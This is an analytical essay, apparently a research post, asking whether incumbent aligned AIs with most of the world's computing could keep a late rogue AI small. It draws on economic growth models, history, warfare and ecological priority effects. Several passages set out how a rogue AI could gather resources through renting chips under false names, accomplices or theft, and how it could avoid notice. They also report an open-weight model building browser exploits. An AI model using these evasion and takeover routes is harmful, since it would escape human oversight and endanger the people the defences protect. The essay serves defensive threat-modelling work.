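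Suppose the incumbents own 90 percent of the world's computing and reserve 1 percent of that, or 0.9 percent of the world's total, for finding and fighting rogue AI. In the example above, this is less than half of what a newcomer would have if it appeared at the start, about three times what it would have if it appeared after one year, and over 100 times what it would have if it appeared after three. Early newcomers are therefore far more dangerous than late ones, even though the incumbents own 90 percent of computing throughout.

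In an emergency the incumbents could switch more chips to defense, but some would be easier to switch than others. OpenAI divided its computing in 2025 about evenly between research and serving its roughly one billion users. A company with that split could stop its experiments for a week without cutting off any users. Taking chips from cloud customers would be harder, because they have contracts and some may be hospitals or banks with emergencies of their own. Somebody would also have to decide that the threat was serious enough, and companies that lost money by reacting to a false alarm would be slower to react the next time.

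Chips also help defenders only if the AIs running on them have useful work to do. A million extra copies of a good AI engineer can look for software flaws very quickly, but they can't make the owner of a water plant install the corrected version.

### What a newcomer could earn, rent or steal

A newcomer that starts with 10,000 chips could grow, and with 5 percent of the world's computing it would be a serious rival to the largest companies. At $2 per chip per hour, renting 5 percent of 50 million H100-equivalents would cost about $44 billion a year, slightly more than Anthropic's current rate of spending on computing and infrastructure.

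Earning that much honestly would be difficult for a latecomer, since it would be selling what everybody else already sells. Epoch AI estimates that the cost of running a language model at a fixed level of performance has fallen by a factor of 9 to 900 per year, depending on the level. Even at the slowest rate, work that cost $1,000 when the first AGI appeared would cost less than $2 three years later. The latecomer could charge only about that much, and would spend most of it on the chips that did the work. By then the incumbents would have used up this source of what Christiano calls "free energy."

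Even if a rogue AI had money, cloud companies and chipmakers could refuse to rent or sell to it if they knew what it was, so it would have to use false names or human accomplices. It would probably avoid the biggest data centers, where a few customers take most of the space and an unknown one would stand out. Most AI computing is elsewhere. More than 60 of the largest sites, including those under construction, make up only about 27 percent of the world's deployed AI computing, according to *US dominates world's largest AI data centers* (Liang, 2026).

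Theft could be faster. On October 29, 2026, hackers took $6.3 billion in bitcoin and other digital currency from Binance, the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange, within minutes. The FBI blamed a North Korean group it calls TraderTraitor (Condon 2026, *FBI blames North Korea for stolen billions from Binance*).

The operation had begun in June. According to Binance's account in AsiaOne's *Binance hackers used fake job interview in $8b attack* (2026), the hackers used a fake job interview and software hidden in an advertisement to get into two engineers' computers, then drained the money using a third engineer's computer. Along the way, they tampered with a developer tool. They exploited Binance's internal AI tools to reach the systems that authorize transfers out of its wallets, according to Kanchwala's *How Did Binance Get Hacked?* (2026).

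Afterwards the stolen money moved through about 12,000 wallets in roughly 40,000 transactions, reaching a new wallet every 25 seconds. Tom Robinson, a co-founder of the blockchain security firm Elliptic, thought this was probably ordinary automation supervised by people, though it looks like the work of an AI. *FBI blames N. Korea's TraderTraitor for Binance theft* (Greig, 2026) also reports that investigators and companies had frozen about $3 billion within days.

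The theft shows what skilled hackers backed by a government can steal, and that an AI tool inside a company can give attackers a way in. It is weaker evidence about what a rogue AI could steal. An AI as good as these hackers could make many attempts at once, which suggests larger losses. But the incumbents' AI would have had years to find the weaknesses such attacks depend on.

If a rogue AI could spend all of the $3.3 billion that nobody froze, it could rent about 190,000 H100-equivalents for a year, or 0.4 percent of a world total of 50 million. In practice it would get less, because launderers would keep some of the money. Michael Barnhart, who investigates North Korean hacking for the security firm DTEX, told Greig that TraderTraitor quickly passes stolen money to Chinese launderers in return for a lump sum or a percentage. Suspected North Korean hackers caused more than $13 billion in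 losses between 2021 and 2026, or a little over $2 billion a year, which is enough to rent about 0.25 percent of the same world total continuously.

Stolen money makes more difference to when a newcomer can start. In the example, $3.3 billion would pay for an AGI one year after the first, provided that somebody would rent the thief 400,000 chips for six months without much scrutiny. The average North Korean cryptocurrency theft in 2026 was $185 million. That amount would almost pay for an AGI in year three, and for twelve in year five. A ban that relied on the cost of training would therefore stop working quite early. But a thief who spent the money on training would still be tiny compared with the incumbents.

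All these estimates suggest that a late newcomer would probably hold well under 1 percent of the world's computing power unless it took over a large company or the incumbents failed to react. It could still be dangerous. If designing a deadly virus takes 1,000 chips for a month, that requirement stays the same whether the incumbents have a million chips or a billion. Pilz and colleagues note that the protein-structure program AlphaFold took about a thousandth of the computing power that GPT-3 did, and that similar tools could help people make biological weapons.

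### The time between the first AGI and cheap AGI

The incumbents' lead in time is often more useful than their lead in chips against a danger that requires a fixed amount of skill and computing. Helen Toner, in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, calls this lead in time an adaptation buffer, the period between when the most advanced models gain a dangerous ability and when that ability is widely available. During this period, people know what attackers will soon be able to do and can prepare.

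Toner, an AI policy researcher, argues against trying to keep such abilities out of dangerous hands forever. She imagines that the amount of uranium needed for a bomb keeps shrinking. Inspectors could watch the big enrichment plants at first, but eventually they would have to watch everyone with a large plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. She says AI often goes from needing a world-class computing cluster to running on a good gaming chip in only a couple of years.

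For some abilities, the buffer has already run out. Researchers at Epoch AI gave GLM 5.3, a model whose weights anyone can download, Firefox security fixes that had not yet reached users. Bogaart and colleagues report that the model identified the flaws from the fixes and built working attacks on six recent versions of the browser, at about $1,000 each and without human help. The researchers ran the test offline and couldn't get the same result with Chrome.

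Toner suggests that developers could lengthen the buffer by delaying the release of weights for the most capable models, and by testing for dangerous abilities early so that preparation starts sooner. In the worked example, keeping the first AGI's weights secret could give the incumbents three years before anybody with $190 million could match it. If somebody stole the weights in the first month, the incumbents would lose nearly all of that time, so securing the weights is one of the first things they would have to finish.

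*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) describes a chain in which somebody develops an AI capability, it spreads, somebody uses it dangerously, the use does some initial harm, and the harm leads to wider damage. Once the capability has spread, society can still make the dangerous use less likely (avoidance), stop the use from causing harm (defense) or limit the damage that follows (remedy). For instance, if criminals use AI to write convincing fake emails, a company can hide its employees' contact details, train them to recognize such emails, and plant false documents on its servers so that whatever the criminals steal is less useful.

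Avoidance works differently against a rogue AI. Bernardi and colleagues count the threat of punishment as avoidance. That threat deters many human criminals but might not deter a machine, so it would be safer to rely on denying the AI what it needs. Before AGI became cheap, cloud companies would have to know who was renting large numbers of chips, banks and exchanges would have to recognize accounts that an AI controls, and firms that make DNA to order would have to screen every order for dangerous sequences.

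Defense would include fixing flaws in widely used software and getting the fixes installed, which can take far longer than finding the flaws. Against disease, Toner's suggestions include stockpiles of protective equipment, better monitoring for outbreaks, and vaccines and drugs that work against many pathogens. She presents her list as a sketch, since she isn't an expert in either field. The incumbents would also have to agree in advance who could redirect computing to defense and who had the authority to shut down a rogue AI. Bernardi and colleagues suggest spare capacity and plans for rapid repair, so that an attack on the power supply, for example, causes a short blackout instead of a long one.

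AI could speed up much of this work, especially the software. It would probably help less with passing laws, building factories or persuading thousands of local utilities to replace their equipment. If those jobs take five years and the buffer lasts three, the incumbents won't finish them in time, however much computing power they own.

Toner says her argument doesn't cover AI takeover. People have often adapted to new tools in the hands of bad actors, but they have no experience with machines smarter than themselves, and she is much less confident that adaptation would work there. A late rogue AI is a somewhat easier case than the one she has in mind, because the incumbents would have been running systems at least as capable for years and could test their defenses against them. They would lose this advantage if the rogue found an ability that nobody had tested for. Pilz and colleagues warn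 that developers may overlook some of their models' dangerous abilities until the models are widely available, which would leave no buffer.

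## Do head starts in wealth and military power last?

A late rogue AI would probably start with a tiny share of the world's computing, but a tiny share can grow. Whether it catches up depends partly on how growth changes with size. A simple rule for this is

dR/dt = aR^b

Here R is somebody's resources and t is time in years. The number a measures how efficiently they turn resources into more resources, and b measures how much being big helps. Dividing by R gives the growth rate, aR^(b − 1). If b is above 1, the growth rate rises with size, so the leader grows faster and the ratio between leader and follower widens. If b is 1, everyone with the same a grows at the same rate and the ratio stays the same. If b is below 1, the follower grows faster and the ratio shrinks.

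Suppose the incumbents start with 99 units and a rogue AI with 1, and that a = 1 and b = 0.5. The square root of each side's resources then rises by half a unit a year. After 20 years the incumbents have about 398 units and the rogue has 121, so the ratio has fallen from 99 to about 3.3. This happens even though the incumbents make no mistakes and their absolute lead grows from 98 units to about 277.

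With b = 2 and a = 0.001, the ratio instead reaches about 195 after five years and 9,801 after ten. Under the formula, the incumbents' resources become infinite a few weeks later, so growth of this kind can only be temporary.

When b is 1, growth is exponential, and a rogue with a higher a can still catch up, like the investment fund that tripled its money while its rival doubled. If the rogue's continuous growth rate exceeds the incumbents' by 1 per year, it grows about 2.7-fold relative to them every year and closes a 99-to-1 gap in about 4.6 years (ln 99). If it starts with only 0.0002 percent of the world's computing, like the newcomer with $15 million in the earlier example, it needs about 13 years. Making the lead a hundred times bigger delays the rogue by only another 4.6 years, so even an enormous lead doesn't protect the incumbents for long against a rogue that grows this much faster.

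### Could a leader outgrow everyone else?

The graphs in *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) also assume that b is 2. This openly speculative essay comes from Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI. Countries have recently doubled their output about every 30 years. AGI could speed this up, because people could spend output on more AI workers and robots, which would produce more output to spend. Most economists don't expect a large acceleration. But if growth did keep speeding up, the biggest economy would pull further ahead and might eventually produce over 99 percent of the world's output without attacking anyone.

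Trade complicates this. The United States produces about a quarter of world output, so if all other countries traded with each other, they would be the bigger economy and would outgrow it. Forethought therefore thinks a country or bloc needs more than half of world output to outgrow the rest, and considers this achievable. Britain's share of world output grew eightfold during the Industrial Revolution, and a similar rise would take the United States to about 70 percent. The United States and its allies together already produce more than half.

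Cutting off trade would be expensive, since no country can make advanced chips alone. But if doing so cut everyone's output to a third, the leader would keep the same share of world output, and an economy that doubled every year would recover in under two years.

Forethought considers copying a more serious objection. China and Japan grew much faster than the United States for long periods, partly because they could adopt technologies developed elsewhere. To prevent such copying, a leader would have to stop spies and hackers, bar its own companies from many profitable sales, and somehow keep foreigners from taking its chips and robots apart. For example, American AI companies would want to sell their AI's advice to German factories, and the machines built with that advice would be in Germany. Forethought tentatively concludes that a leader could outgrow the rest of the world only through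 a determined, coordinated effort to block copying.

One commenter on the LessWrong forum's version of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* expects far fewer leaks once AI systems have replaced human researchers, because no human would know the secrets any more. The commenter thinks even a small nation could then outgrow everyone else if it had a big enough head start and nobody attacked it or imposed a very strong embargo. That may be right, but only if the AI systems that know the secrets are loyal.

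The incumbents in our case would together produce far more than half of the world's output, so they would be big enough to outgrow a rival they had cut off. But a rogue AI that rents computers under a false name is part of their economy. It can buy the newest chips and services at the same prices as everyone else, so its resources can grow about as fast as theirs, and its share needn't shrink. The incumbents can outgrow it only after they have found it and cut it off, and by then they could probably shut it down.

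Forethought also considers whether one company could outgrow the rest of the world. In its example, a company with a monopoly on the best AI acquires $1 trillion worth of factories, robots and other physical capital. If this capital doubled every month for nine months, it would be worth $512 trillion, compared with about $400 trillion for the rest of the world. Forethought estimated a doubling time of about a year soon after AGI, but later thought faster doubling was more plausible. A rogue AI with $15 million would need 25 doublings to pass $400 trillion. Even if the rest of the world didn't grow, that would take about two years at one doubling a month and 25 years at one a year.

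A temporary lead could become permanent if the leader used it to claim something that nobody can copy. Forethought points out that once technology stops improving, followers will catch up with a leader whose only advantage is better technology. But less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth, and a leader who had 90 percent of world output when it became possible to collect the rest might claim 90 percent of that too, and keep it. A rogue AI that appeared afterwards would have little of the solar system left to claim.

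### When does a lead feed itself?

Sytsma (2026), in *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a report for the research organization RAND, models two blocs, one of which gets AGI first. The leader can be ahead in the quality of its AI, in how widely it uses AI, and in hardware. For AI quality, the gap changes according to

d(Δx)/dt = φ + λΔx + βΔz

Δx is the gap in quality and Δz is the gap in use, both on a logarithmic scale. φ is the leader's initial advantage, which fades once the head start is over, and β measures how much a bloc improves its AI by using it. If λ is negative, the follower's copying shrinks the gap. If λ is positive, better AI speeds up further improvement, so the gap reinforces itself, much as it does when b is above 1.

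Sytsma ran thousands of simulations with head starts of 3 to 24 months. The gap closed in 20 to 24 percent of them, however long the head start was. In 39 to 62 percent, the leader's income grew to more than 100 times the follower's within 20 years, more often after longer head starts. λ was positive in 96 percent of these cases.

We shouldn't read those percentages as forecasts. Sytsma gave every value of λ between −0.3 and 0.5 an equal chance, so about five eighths of the simulations assumed self-reinforcing progress from the beginning. The model also leaves out loss of control over AI. It is more useful for comparing leads with and without self-reinforcing progress. In one set of tests, the follower took moderately strong measures against the leader once the income gap reached fivefold. These measures prevented a hundredfold gap in about two thirds of the cases without self-reinforcing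 progress, but in only 6 percent of the cases with it.

This helps the incumbents if they are the ones whose progress speeds up further progress. But a rogue AI that somehow got ahead of them in AI research would be just as hard to stop. So the incumbents have a strong reason to keep improving their own AI after the first AGI, and to watch for anyone improving faster.

### Companies that entered a market first

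For a long time, the evidence seemed to show that the first company to enter a market usually keeps a large part of it. Earlier studies put these pioneers' average market share at about 30 percent. But most of those studies used databases that contained only surviving companies, and they relied on one person at each company to say when it had entered the market. In one database, 52 percent of the companies, including some that competed directly with each other, described themselves as pioneers.

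Golder and Tellis (1993), in *Pioneer Advantage*, instead used articles and books written, where possible, while each market was new. They studied 50 kinds of product, from chewing gum to video recorders, and calculated results for the 36 where they could identify the first seller. Of those pioneers, 47 percent had failed, meaning the original brand was no longer on sale in that market. Including the failures, the pioneers' average market share was 10 percent, and only four of the 36 still led their markets. Without the failures, the average is 19 percent, so survivor bias explains about half of the difference from the earlier studies.

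Companies that led while the market was first growing quickly did much better. They entered 13 years after the pioneer on average, but only 8 percent failed, and 53 percent still led their markets when Golder and Tellis did their study. For example, 3M was selling copiers nine years before Xerox, though many people think Xerox was first. Golder and Tellis suggest that these early leaders succeeded because they spotted an opportunity and were willing to commit large resources to it.

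The incumbents in our case resemble the early leaders more than the pioneers. They would have most of the world's computing and wealth, which is a much bigger advantage than having started first. Fast technological change doesn't seem to cancel this advantage. Among durable goods, such as household appliances, two thirds of the pioneers failed, and Golder and Tellis think faster technological change is probably the reason. But only 11 percent of the early leaders in durable goods failed, and 61 percent still led. There were only 18 such markets, so the exact figures are unreliable.

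Less comfortingly, almost half of all the early leaders eventually lost first place. A company can stay in business in second place, but losing first place could be a catastrophe for the incumbents. However, the incumbents could take away a rogue AI's computers, while companies mostly have to beat their rivals by selling better products.

### Countries and families over centuries

Some economists think technological leads can last for hundreds of years. *Was the Wealth of Nations Determined in 1000 BC?* (Comin, Easterly and Gong, 2010) records which technologies people were using in the territories of more than 100 modern countries in 1000 BC, at the start of the first century AD and in 1500 AD. It covers 12 technologies for each of the two earlier dates, including very basic ones such as wheeled vehicles, and 24 for 1500, including paper, steel and ocean-going ships. Each country gets a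 score between 0 and 1.

A country's technology score for 1500 accounts for 18 percent of the variation in income per person in 2002 (measured on a logarithmic scale). That rises to 50 percent if the score is based on where the ancestors of today's population lived in 1500. The adjustment matters most for countries like the United States and Australia, where European settlers brought their technology with them and largely replaced the original inhabitants. The scores for 1000 BC predict technology in 1500 well, but they don't reliably predict income today.

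Comin and colleagues use an equation much like the growth rule above, in which the technology a country adds depends on some power of what it already has. They think that power is about 1, because early differences seem to have lasted without growing explosively. Even so, China lost its lead over Western Europe. In 1000 BC, China scored 0.9 for technology and Western Europe 0.65, but by 1500 Western Europe was slightly ahead, at 0.94 to 0.88.

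The statistics behind this kind of study are less reliable than they look. Neighboring countries tend to resemble each other, so a hundred countries provide much less evidence than a hundred independent cases would. Conley and Kelly (2024), in *The Standard Errors of Persistence*, simulated pairs of unrelated variables that varied smoothly across a map, as historical data often do. A common method that ignores this problem found a statistically significant link in 38 percent of the pairs, when it should have found one in about 5 percent.

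Conley and Kelly then retested one result from each of 30 published studies. For the result from Comin and colleagues, the p-value (the chance of seeing a link at least that strong if none exists) was originally 0.002. It rose to 0.829 when they added simple controls for latitude and region of the world. Conley and Kelly emphasize that they aren't trying to disprove any particular study, and Comin and colleagues' finding about 1500 had survived their own checks for continent and distance from the equator. I still wouldn't put much weight on that finding. *Another, Simpler Look*, which follows up to eleven regions over as much as ten thousand years, finds that the rankings of regions stay stable only for limited periods.

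Family fortunes also fade, but slowly. Clark and Cummins (2015), in *Intergenerational wealth mobility in England, 1858-2012*, used rare surnames to track the wealth at death of 18,869 people, and found a significant correlation even between relatives five generations apart. Barone and Mocetti, in *Intergenerational mobility in the very long run*, matched people living in Florence in 1427 with people who had the same surnames there in 2011. They estimate that the elasticity of earnings between the two groups is about 0.04, which means that someone whose ancestors earned twice as much can expect to earn about 3 percent more today. Over the same period, with that elasticity, a 99-to-1 lead in earnings would shrink to about 1.2 to 1. The link was stronger for wealth.

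Families lose their leads partly for reasons that wouldn't apply to AI. Rich people die and divide their property among several children, some of whom are bad with money. An AI system can manage a fortune indefinitely without losing motivation or skill. But the incumbents include the people the AI works for, who will still die, quarrel and sell their shares. In any case, the dangerous period after the first AGI would probably last years or decades, and most of the leads in these studies would barely have changed in that time.

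### Armies and fleets

Being richer helps a country win wars, but much less reliably than one might expect. In 1940 the Allies had more tanks than Germany on the western front, and France still fell in six weeks. Germany concentrated its tanks and moved them quickly, and the Allied commanders reacted too slowly. With Soviet and Chinese help, North Vietnam outlasted the United States. The Taliban retook Kabul in 2021 after fighting a coalition of far richer countries for twenty years.

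In both of those longer wars, the weaker side often avoided battles where its enemy's firepower would count most, and a rogue AI could do the same by hiding. But the United States could also give up and go home, because its own territory was never at risk. The incumbents would have nowhere else to go, so they should be willing to fight for much longer. A rogue AI would also lack a friendly population to shelter it, unless it could recruit one.

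A military lead lasts longer if the weapon is hard to copy. The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in 1949, only four years after the United States, partly because spies had given it the design. Advanced jet engines have been harder to copy. China was still putting Russian engines in many of its fighters in the 2010s, although it had plenty of examples to study. Making such engines takes skill with materials and manufacturing that nobody can learn just by taking one apart.

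AI depends on weights, which a thief can copy overnight, and on chip factories, which are at least as hard to reproduce as jet engines. A thief could therefore have the incumbents' best AI but run far fewer copies of it than they can.

Sometimes the leader's own invention wipes out much of its lead. In 1906 Britain launched the battleship *Dreadnought*, which was faster than most battleships and had ten 12-inch guns when most had four heavy guns. It made all older battleships much less valuable, and Britain had more of those than anyone else. Germany no longer had to match that whole fleet, and could start building dreadnoughts when Britain had only a few.

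The dreadnought devalued Britain's old ships, and Britain couldn't have avoided this by holding back, because the United States and Japan were already working on similar ships. But Britain still had the money and shipyards to build new ships. It built dreadnoughts faster than Germany did, and had clearly more of them when war broke out in 1914.

Like the old ships, the incumbents' data centers and security systems could become obsolete. AI might invent things so quickly that this happens within a year or two. If the replacements need big factories, the incumbents should be able to build more of them than a rogue AI could, even if the rogue AI thinks of them first. But the incumbents' factories won't help much if anyone can make the replacements cheaply.

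### Which leads would last after AGI?

The incumbents' lead in chips, factories and money looks fairly durable. It is hard to steal more than a small part of these assets, and size may be an advantage in AI research, at least for some years, because whoever has more chips can run more AI researchers. To keep this lead, the incumbents would have to go on investing, which may be difficult because a company that already dominates its market has less to gain from the next improvement than a challenger does.

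The incumbents' lead in AI quality is much less secure. Somebody could steal the weights, which the incumbents can guard against, but AI abilities might also reach a ceiling, which they can't prevent.

The incumbents also have to avoid selling their technology to the rogue. Historical leaders often sold their best technology to the people who later overtook them, and usually made money by doing so. Aligned AI companies would have the same financial incentive to sell without checking who their customers are.

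On this evidence, I think the reply's third premise, that the head start lasts, is likely to be true of resources for at least several years, and perhaps for decades. To catch up by ordinary economic means, a rogue AI that starts with a ten-thousandth of the world's computing power would have to sustain extraordinary growth without anybody noticing. It would have a better chance if it could win without catching up, as Germany in 1940 and the Taliban did against enemies with more resources.

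## When do established species and microbes keep newcomers out?

Ecologists can test the effect of arrival order by experiment, which historians can't do for events such as Britain building dreadnoughts before Germany. They can grow the same plant species together several times, change only which one arrives first, and measure the difference. If early arrivals change how well later ones grow, survive or reproduce, ecologists call this a priority effect.

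### A head start of three weeks

In *The exotic species Senecio inaequidens pays the price for arriving late* (2019), Delory, Weidlich and colleagues grew South African ragwort with native European grassland plants in 40 large pots in a German greenhouse. The ragwort is a weed that came to Europe as seeds in sheep's wool. They sowed it 21 days before the native plants in some pots, 21 days after them in others, and on the same day in the rest. They cut and weighed all the plants 60 days after the first sowing.

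Ragwort made up 40 percent of the weight above ground when all the plants started together, 96 percent when it had a three-week head start, and less than 0.6 percent when it arrived three weeks late.

The late ragwort also had less time to grow, 39 days instead of 60. To allow for this, Delory and colleagues sowed all the species on the later date in some pots. The late ragwort weighed 96 to 99 percent less than ragwort of the same age in those pots, so the shorter growing time doesn't explain the result. When the native grasses were sown second, they also weighed less, by 77 to 93 percent, than grasses of the same age sown at the same time as the ragwort.

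In a 2015 review, the ecologist Tadashi Fukami distinguished two ways early species affect later ones. They can use up light, water, nutrients and space, which he calls niche preemption, or change the habitat, which he calls niche modification, for example by releasing chemicals that slow other plants' growth. Preemption can only harm latecomers, but modification sometimes helps them, as when clover and other legumes enrich the soil with nitrogen. Delory and colleagues expected legumes to help the late-arriving ragwort, but it did equally badly with and without them. Its leaves and stems contained less nitrogen than those of ragwort that had started at the same time as the natives, which suggests that the earlier plants had already taken most of the nitrogen it needed.

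Aligned AIs that came first would hinder a late rogue AI by already doing most of the profitable work. They would also help it, because they would have built the data centers it could rent.

### How long the advantage lasts

Most head starts have smaller effects than this one. *Meta-analysis identifies native priority as a mechanism that supports the restoration* combined 29 results from 11 publications and found that sowing native plants first suppressed invaders by a little over 60 percent on average. The effect was not statistically significant in field experiments, or in experiments that lasted more than six months. The clearest evidence for head starts therefore comes from short experiments in sheltered conditions, but there are too few results to show that head starts fail in real fields.

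A longer head start seems to help. In *Role of priority effects in invasive plant species management*, native plants that arrived six weeks before giant ragweed controlled it better than those that arrived three weeks before. But *Germination speed modulates priority effects* points out that the order in which seedlings emerge also matters, so a seed that lands first but sprouts slowly can lose its lead. Similarly, the incumbents' lead over a rogue AI would help them only once their defenses were working.

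New resources can partly make up for arriving late. Wei, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Growth and Competition of the Tropical Invader Chromolaena odorata*, grew Siam weed, an aggressive tropical shrub from the Americas, with six species native to China. Weeds that arrived late weighed 75 to 88 percent less than weeds that arrived with the natives. Adding nitrogen to the soil made the late weeds about four to five times as heavy, even though the native plants could use it too. The late weeds were still 55 to 74 percent lighter than fertilized weeds that had arrived with the natives.

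A fast-growing economy is like a plot that someone keeps fertilizing. If the world's computing grows 2.5-fold in a year, as in the earlier worked example, at least 60 percent of it is new by the end of the year. The incumbents therefore have to get most of the new chips as well as hold on to the ones they had at the start.

Arrival order also seems to matter most between close competitors. *Experimental evaluation of the importance of colonization history* describes an experiment that varied the order in which bacteria colonized the gut. The order affected the abundance of 20 bacterial types, but not of any broader group, such as a genus or family. A rogue AI that wanted chips, customers and electricity would be a close competitor of the incumbents, so their head start would hinder it more than an AI that could rely on resources they didn't use.

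### Slowing invaders without stopping them

In 1958 the English ecologist Charles Elton argued that communities with many species are harder to invade than simple ones. Ecologists now use the term "biotic resistance" for anything resident species do that reduces a newcomer's success.

Levine, Adler and Yelenik (2004), in *Meta-analysis of biotic resistance to exotic plant invasions*, combined the results of many studies of invading plants. Competing plants, plant-eating animals and a greater diversity of resident species all made it much harder for individual invaders to establish themselves and grow. Soil fungi had no such effect. However, they found little evidence that residents could keep invaders out completely. More often, residents limited how common the invaders became after getting in.

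A weed that never exceeds 1 percent of a meadow does the meadow little harm, but a rogue AI kept that small could still cause a catastrophe.

By eating invading plants, the animals reduced invasions about as effectively as the plants that competed with the invaders for resources. Incumbent aligned AIs probably shouldn't rely only on outcompeting a rogue AI, since they can also shut down its computers.

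Adding a native species to a small plot can make that plot harder to invade. Surveys of large areas, however, often seem to contradict Elton, because places with more native species tend to have more foreign ones too. Levine and D'Antonio, who compared these surveys with experiments, attribute the pattern to differences other than diversity, such as resources and disturbance. For example, a fertile valley suits many native plants and many foreign ones.

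Anyone who counts rogue AIs could run into the same problem. Countries with the most AI companies might also have the most rogue AIs, because more people there train models and more chips are for rent. This wouldn't mean the companies' defenses were useless.

### How gut bacteria starve a pathogen

The microbes in a healthy gut make it hard for disease-causing bacteria to settle there, an effect biologists call colonization resistance. In *Microbiome diversity protects against pathogens by nutrient blocking*, Spragge, Bakkeren and colleagues (2023) tested 100 strains of human gut bacteria against two pathogens, *Salmonella* and *Klebsiella pneumoniae*. For a harder test of the ten best harmless strains, they grew each strain alone, added the pathogen, moved some of the mixture into fresh food after a day, and counted the pathogen a day later.

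Most of the ten species gave no noticeable protection on their own. Even against the most protective one, a harmless strain of *E. coli*, the pathogens reached between 100 million and a billion cells per milliliter. But all ten together cut *Salmonella* about a hundredfold and *Klebsiella* more than a thousandfold. If protection had only grown in proportion to the number of species, ten species would have cut the pathogens tenfold. The protection also depended heavily on *E. coli*. Even large communities did little without it, although it did little by itself.

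Spragge and colleagues explain this by what the bacteria eat. *E. coli* is related to both pathogens and eats many of the same nutrients, but other species have to eat the rest. Diversity helps because it makes the residents more likely to eat everything the pathogen can. Communities with different numbers of species gave similar protection if their diets overlapped with the pathogen's to the same extent. In some parts of the body, a few species are enough. *Microbiome ecology and antibiotic treatment failure* notes that the bacteria in the vagina also protect against pathogens, although a few species of *Lactobacillus* dominate there.

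To test their explanation, Spragge and colleagues added galactitol, a sugar alcohol that both pathogens can eat. Among the ten residents, only *E. coli* can eat it. When the researchers replaced that *E. coli* with a strain engineered not to absorb galactitol, the community no longer kept the pathogens out. Protection returned if *E. coli* could eat galactitol, or if the researchers engineered *Salmonella* so that it couldn't.

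Incumbents who owned 99 percent of the world's wealth could have the same weakness if they left a rogue AI something it could use to grow, such as forgotten servers or a kind of fraud that no bank looks for.

A pathogen's close relatives are often the best defenders against it. *Mechanisms conferring multi-layered protection against intestinal Salmonella Typhimurium infection* also reports that competition for nutrients is particularly effective between closely related bacteria. Similarly, AI systems that resemble a rogue AI should be good at predicting what it will look for, though defenders that are too much alike could share a flaw.

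Spragge and colleagues found the same pattern in mice that had no gut microbes until the researchers gave them some, though it took more species to protect a mouse than a test tube. But the researchers used a form of *Salmonella* that doesn't cause disease, because ordinary *Salmonella* inflames the gut and can quickly kill poorly protected mice, which would have made the comparison impossible. So the experiment shows how well residents compete with *Salmonella* that can't inflame the gut, one of its main ways of overcoming them. According to *The microbiota*, pathogens can get past the residents by disrupting them, exploiting available nutrients, and using the body's own inflammation to their advantage.

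### What antibiotics do to the defenders

Broad-spectrum antibiotics can remove this protection because they kill many kinds of bacteria, including harmless ones. According to *Role of the gut microbiota in nutrient competition and protection*, antibiotic-resistant bacteria and *C. difficile*, which causes severe diarrhea, can then colonize the gut and even dominate it. With fewer resident bacteria, pathogens face less competition for food, and the habitat changes too. Some gut bacteria cause the body to keep oxygen in the gut low. *The gut microbiota and host immunity synergistically orchestrate colonization resistance* describes how antibiotics that disrupt these bacteria let oxygen rise, which helps certain pathogens spread.

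Governments could make a similar mistake after a first serious incident with a rogue AI by switching off every AI system of the same general kind, which might include the systems that were keeping other rogues small. A rogue that disabled most of the incumbents' AI for a few days would create the same opening for itself.

### Immune memory

The immune system can also learn from earlier infections. When a virus first infects somebody, the body has only a few cells that recognize it well and needs a week or two to produce enough of them. Some of these cells survive as memory cells, which respond much faster if the virus returns.

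Measles returned to the Faroe Islands in 1846 after 65 years and infected about 6,000 of the roughly 7,800 inhabitants. The Danish physician Peter Panum found that none of the old people who had caught measles in 1781 caught it again. The islanders had much the same food, houses and doctors, but only the oldest had been exposed to measles before.

Immune memory helps much less against a new virus, or an old one that has changed enough. Vaccines let the body prepare for a known virus without the danger of a real infection. The incumbents' test attacks on their own AI systems would work much like a vaccine, and would also help less against a new kind of attack.

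### Invaders that residents had no defense against

In 1904 a forester at the Bronx Zoo in New York noticed that its American chestnut trees were dying. The cause was chestnut blight, a fungus from East Asia that killed three to four billion chestnuts over the next half century. The American chestnut had grown in the eastern United States for thousands of years and was one of the most common trees there. Being common and long established didn't protect it, because the fungus fed on the tree instead of competing with it for light or soil, and the abundance of chestnuts helped the fungus spread. Many Asian chestnuts can survive the blight because they evolved alongside it.

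The birds of Guam, an island in the western Pacific, had no experience of snakes that climb trees and hunt at night. The brown tree snake arrived soon after the Second World War, probably in military cargo, and had wiped out most of the island's native forest birds by the 1980s. Biologists had also suspected disease and pesticides, and the ecologist Julie Savidge assembled the evidence against the snake too late to save most of the birds.

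A rogue AI that could take over other people's computers would resemble the fungus more than the ragwort. The more computers the incumbents owned, the more the AI could use, unless they had secured the machines. The incumbents might also lose time by blaming early damage on something else, as the biologists on Guam did.

### One success in a hundred attempts

Most species that people carry to new places never become a serious problem there, but people carry a great many. If each of n independent introductions has a chance p of succeeding, the chance that at least one succeeds is

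1 − (1 − p)^n

If each introduction has a 1 percent chance of succeeding, the chance that at least one of 100 succeeds is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63 percent, much as with the thousand rogue AIs in the earlier example. To keep that chance below 1 percent, each introduction's chance of success could be no higher than about 1 in 10,000.

A newcomer that has failed many times can still succeed later. South African ragwort reached Europe repeatedly with imported wool, and botanists first saw it in Germany in the late nineteenth century. Delory and colleagues report that it began to spread across the country only after a delay of nearly 80 years, mainly from a population that started in Belgium. It grows mostly on disturbed ground, such as railway edges, where it has few competitors.

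The formula is too pessimistic if the attempts aren't independent. Suppose a plant species has a 1 percent chance of being able to survive the local winters, and is certain to spread if it can survive them. A hundred introductions still have only a 1 percent chance of success, because they all depend on the same fact. Some of the danger from rogue AI may be like this. If the main question is whether a certain cheap weapon is possible, a thousand rogues that all need it aren't making independent attempts.

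Defenders can also lower the chance that any attempt ever succeeds by learning from failed attempts, but only from those they notice. Suppose the first attempt has a 1 percent chance of success and each failure lets the defenders cut the next attempt's chance by a tenth, to 0.9 percent, then 0.81 percent, and so on. The chance that any attempt ever succeeds then stays below 10 percent, however many there are.

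### Planning on both sides

People can know that a new species is coming and agree to keep it out, which grasses can't do with ragwort. Inspectors on Guam use trained dogs to search outgoing cargo for snakes, which has helped protect Hawaii. If each of 100 dangerous arrivals has an independent 1 percent chance of establishing the species, the chance that at least one does so is 63 percent. Stopping 90 of them lowers that chance to a little under 10 percent.

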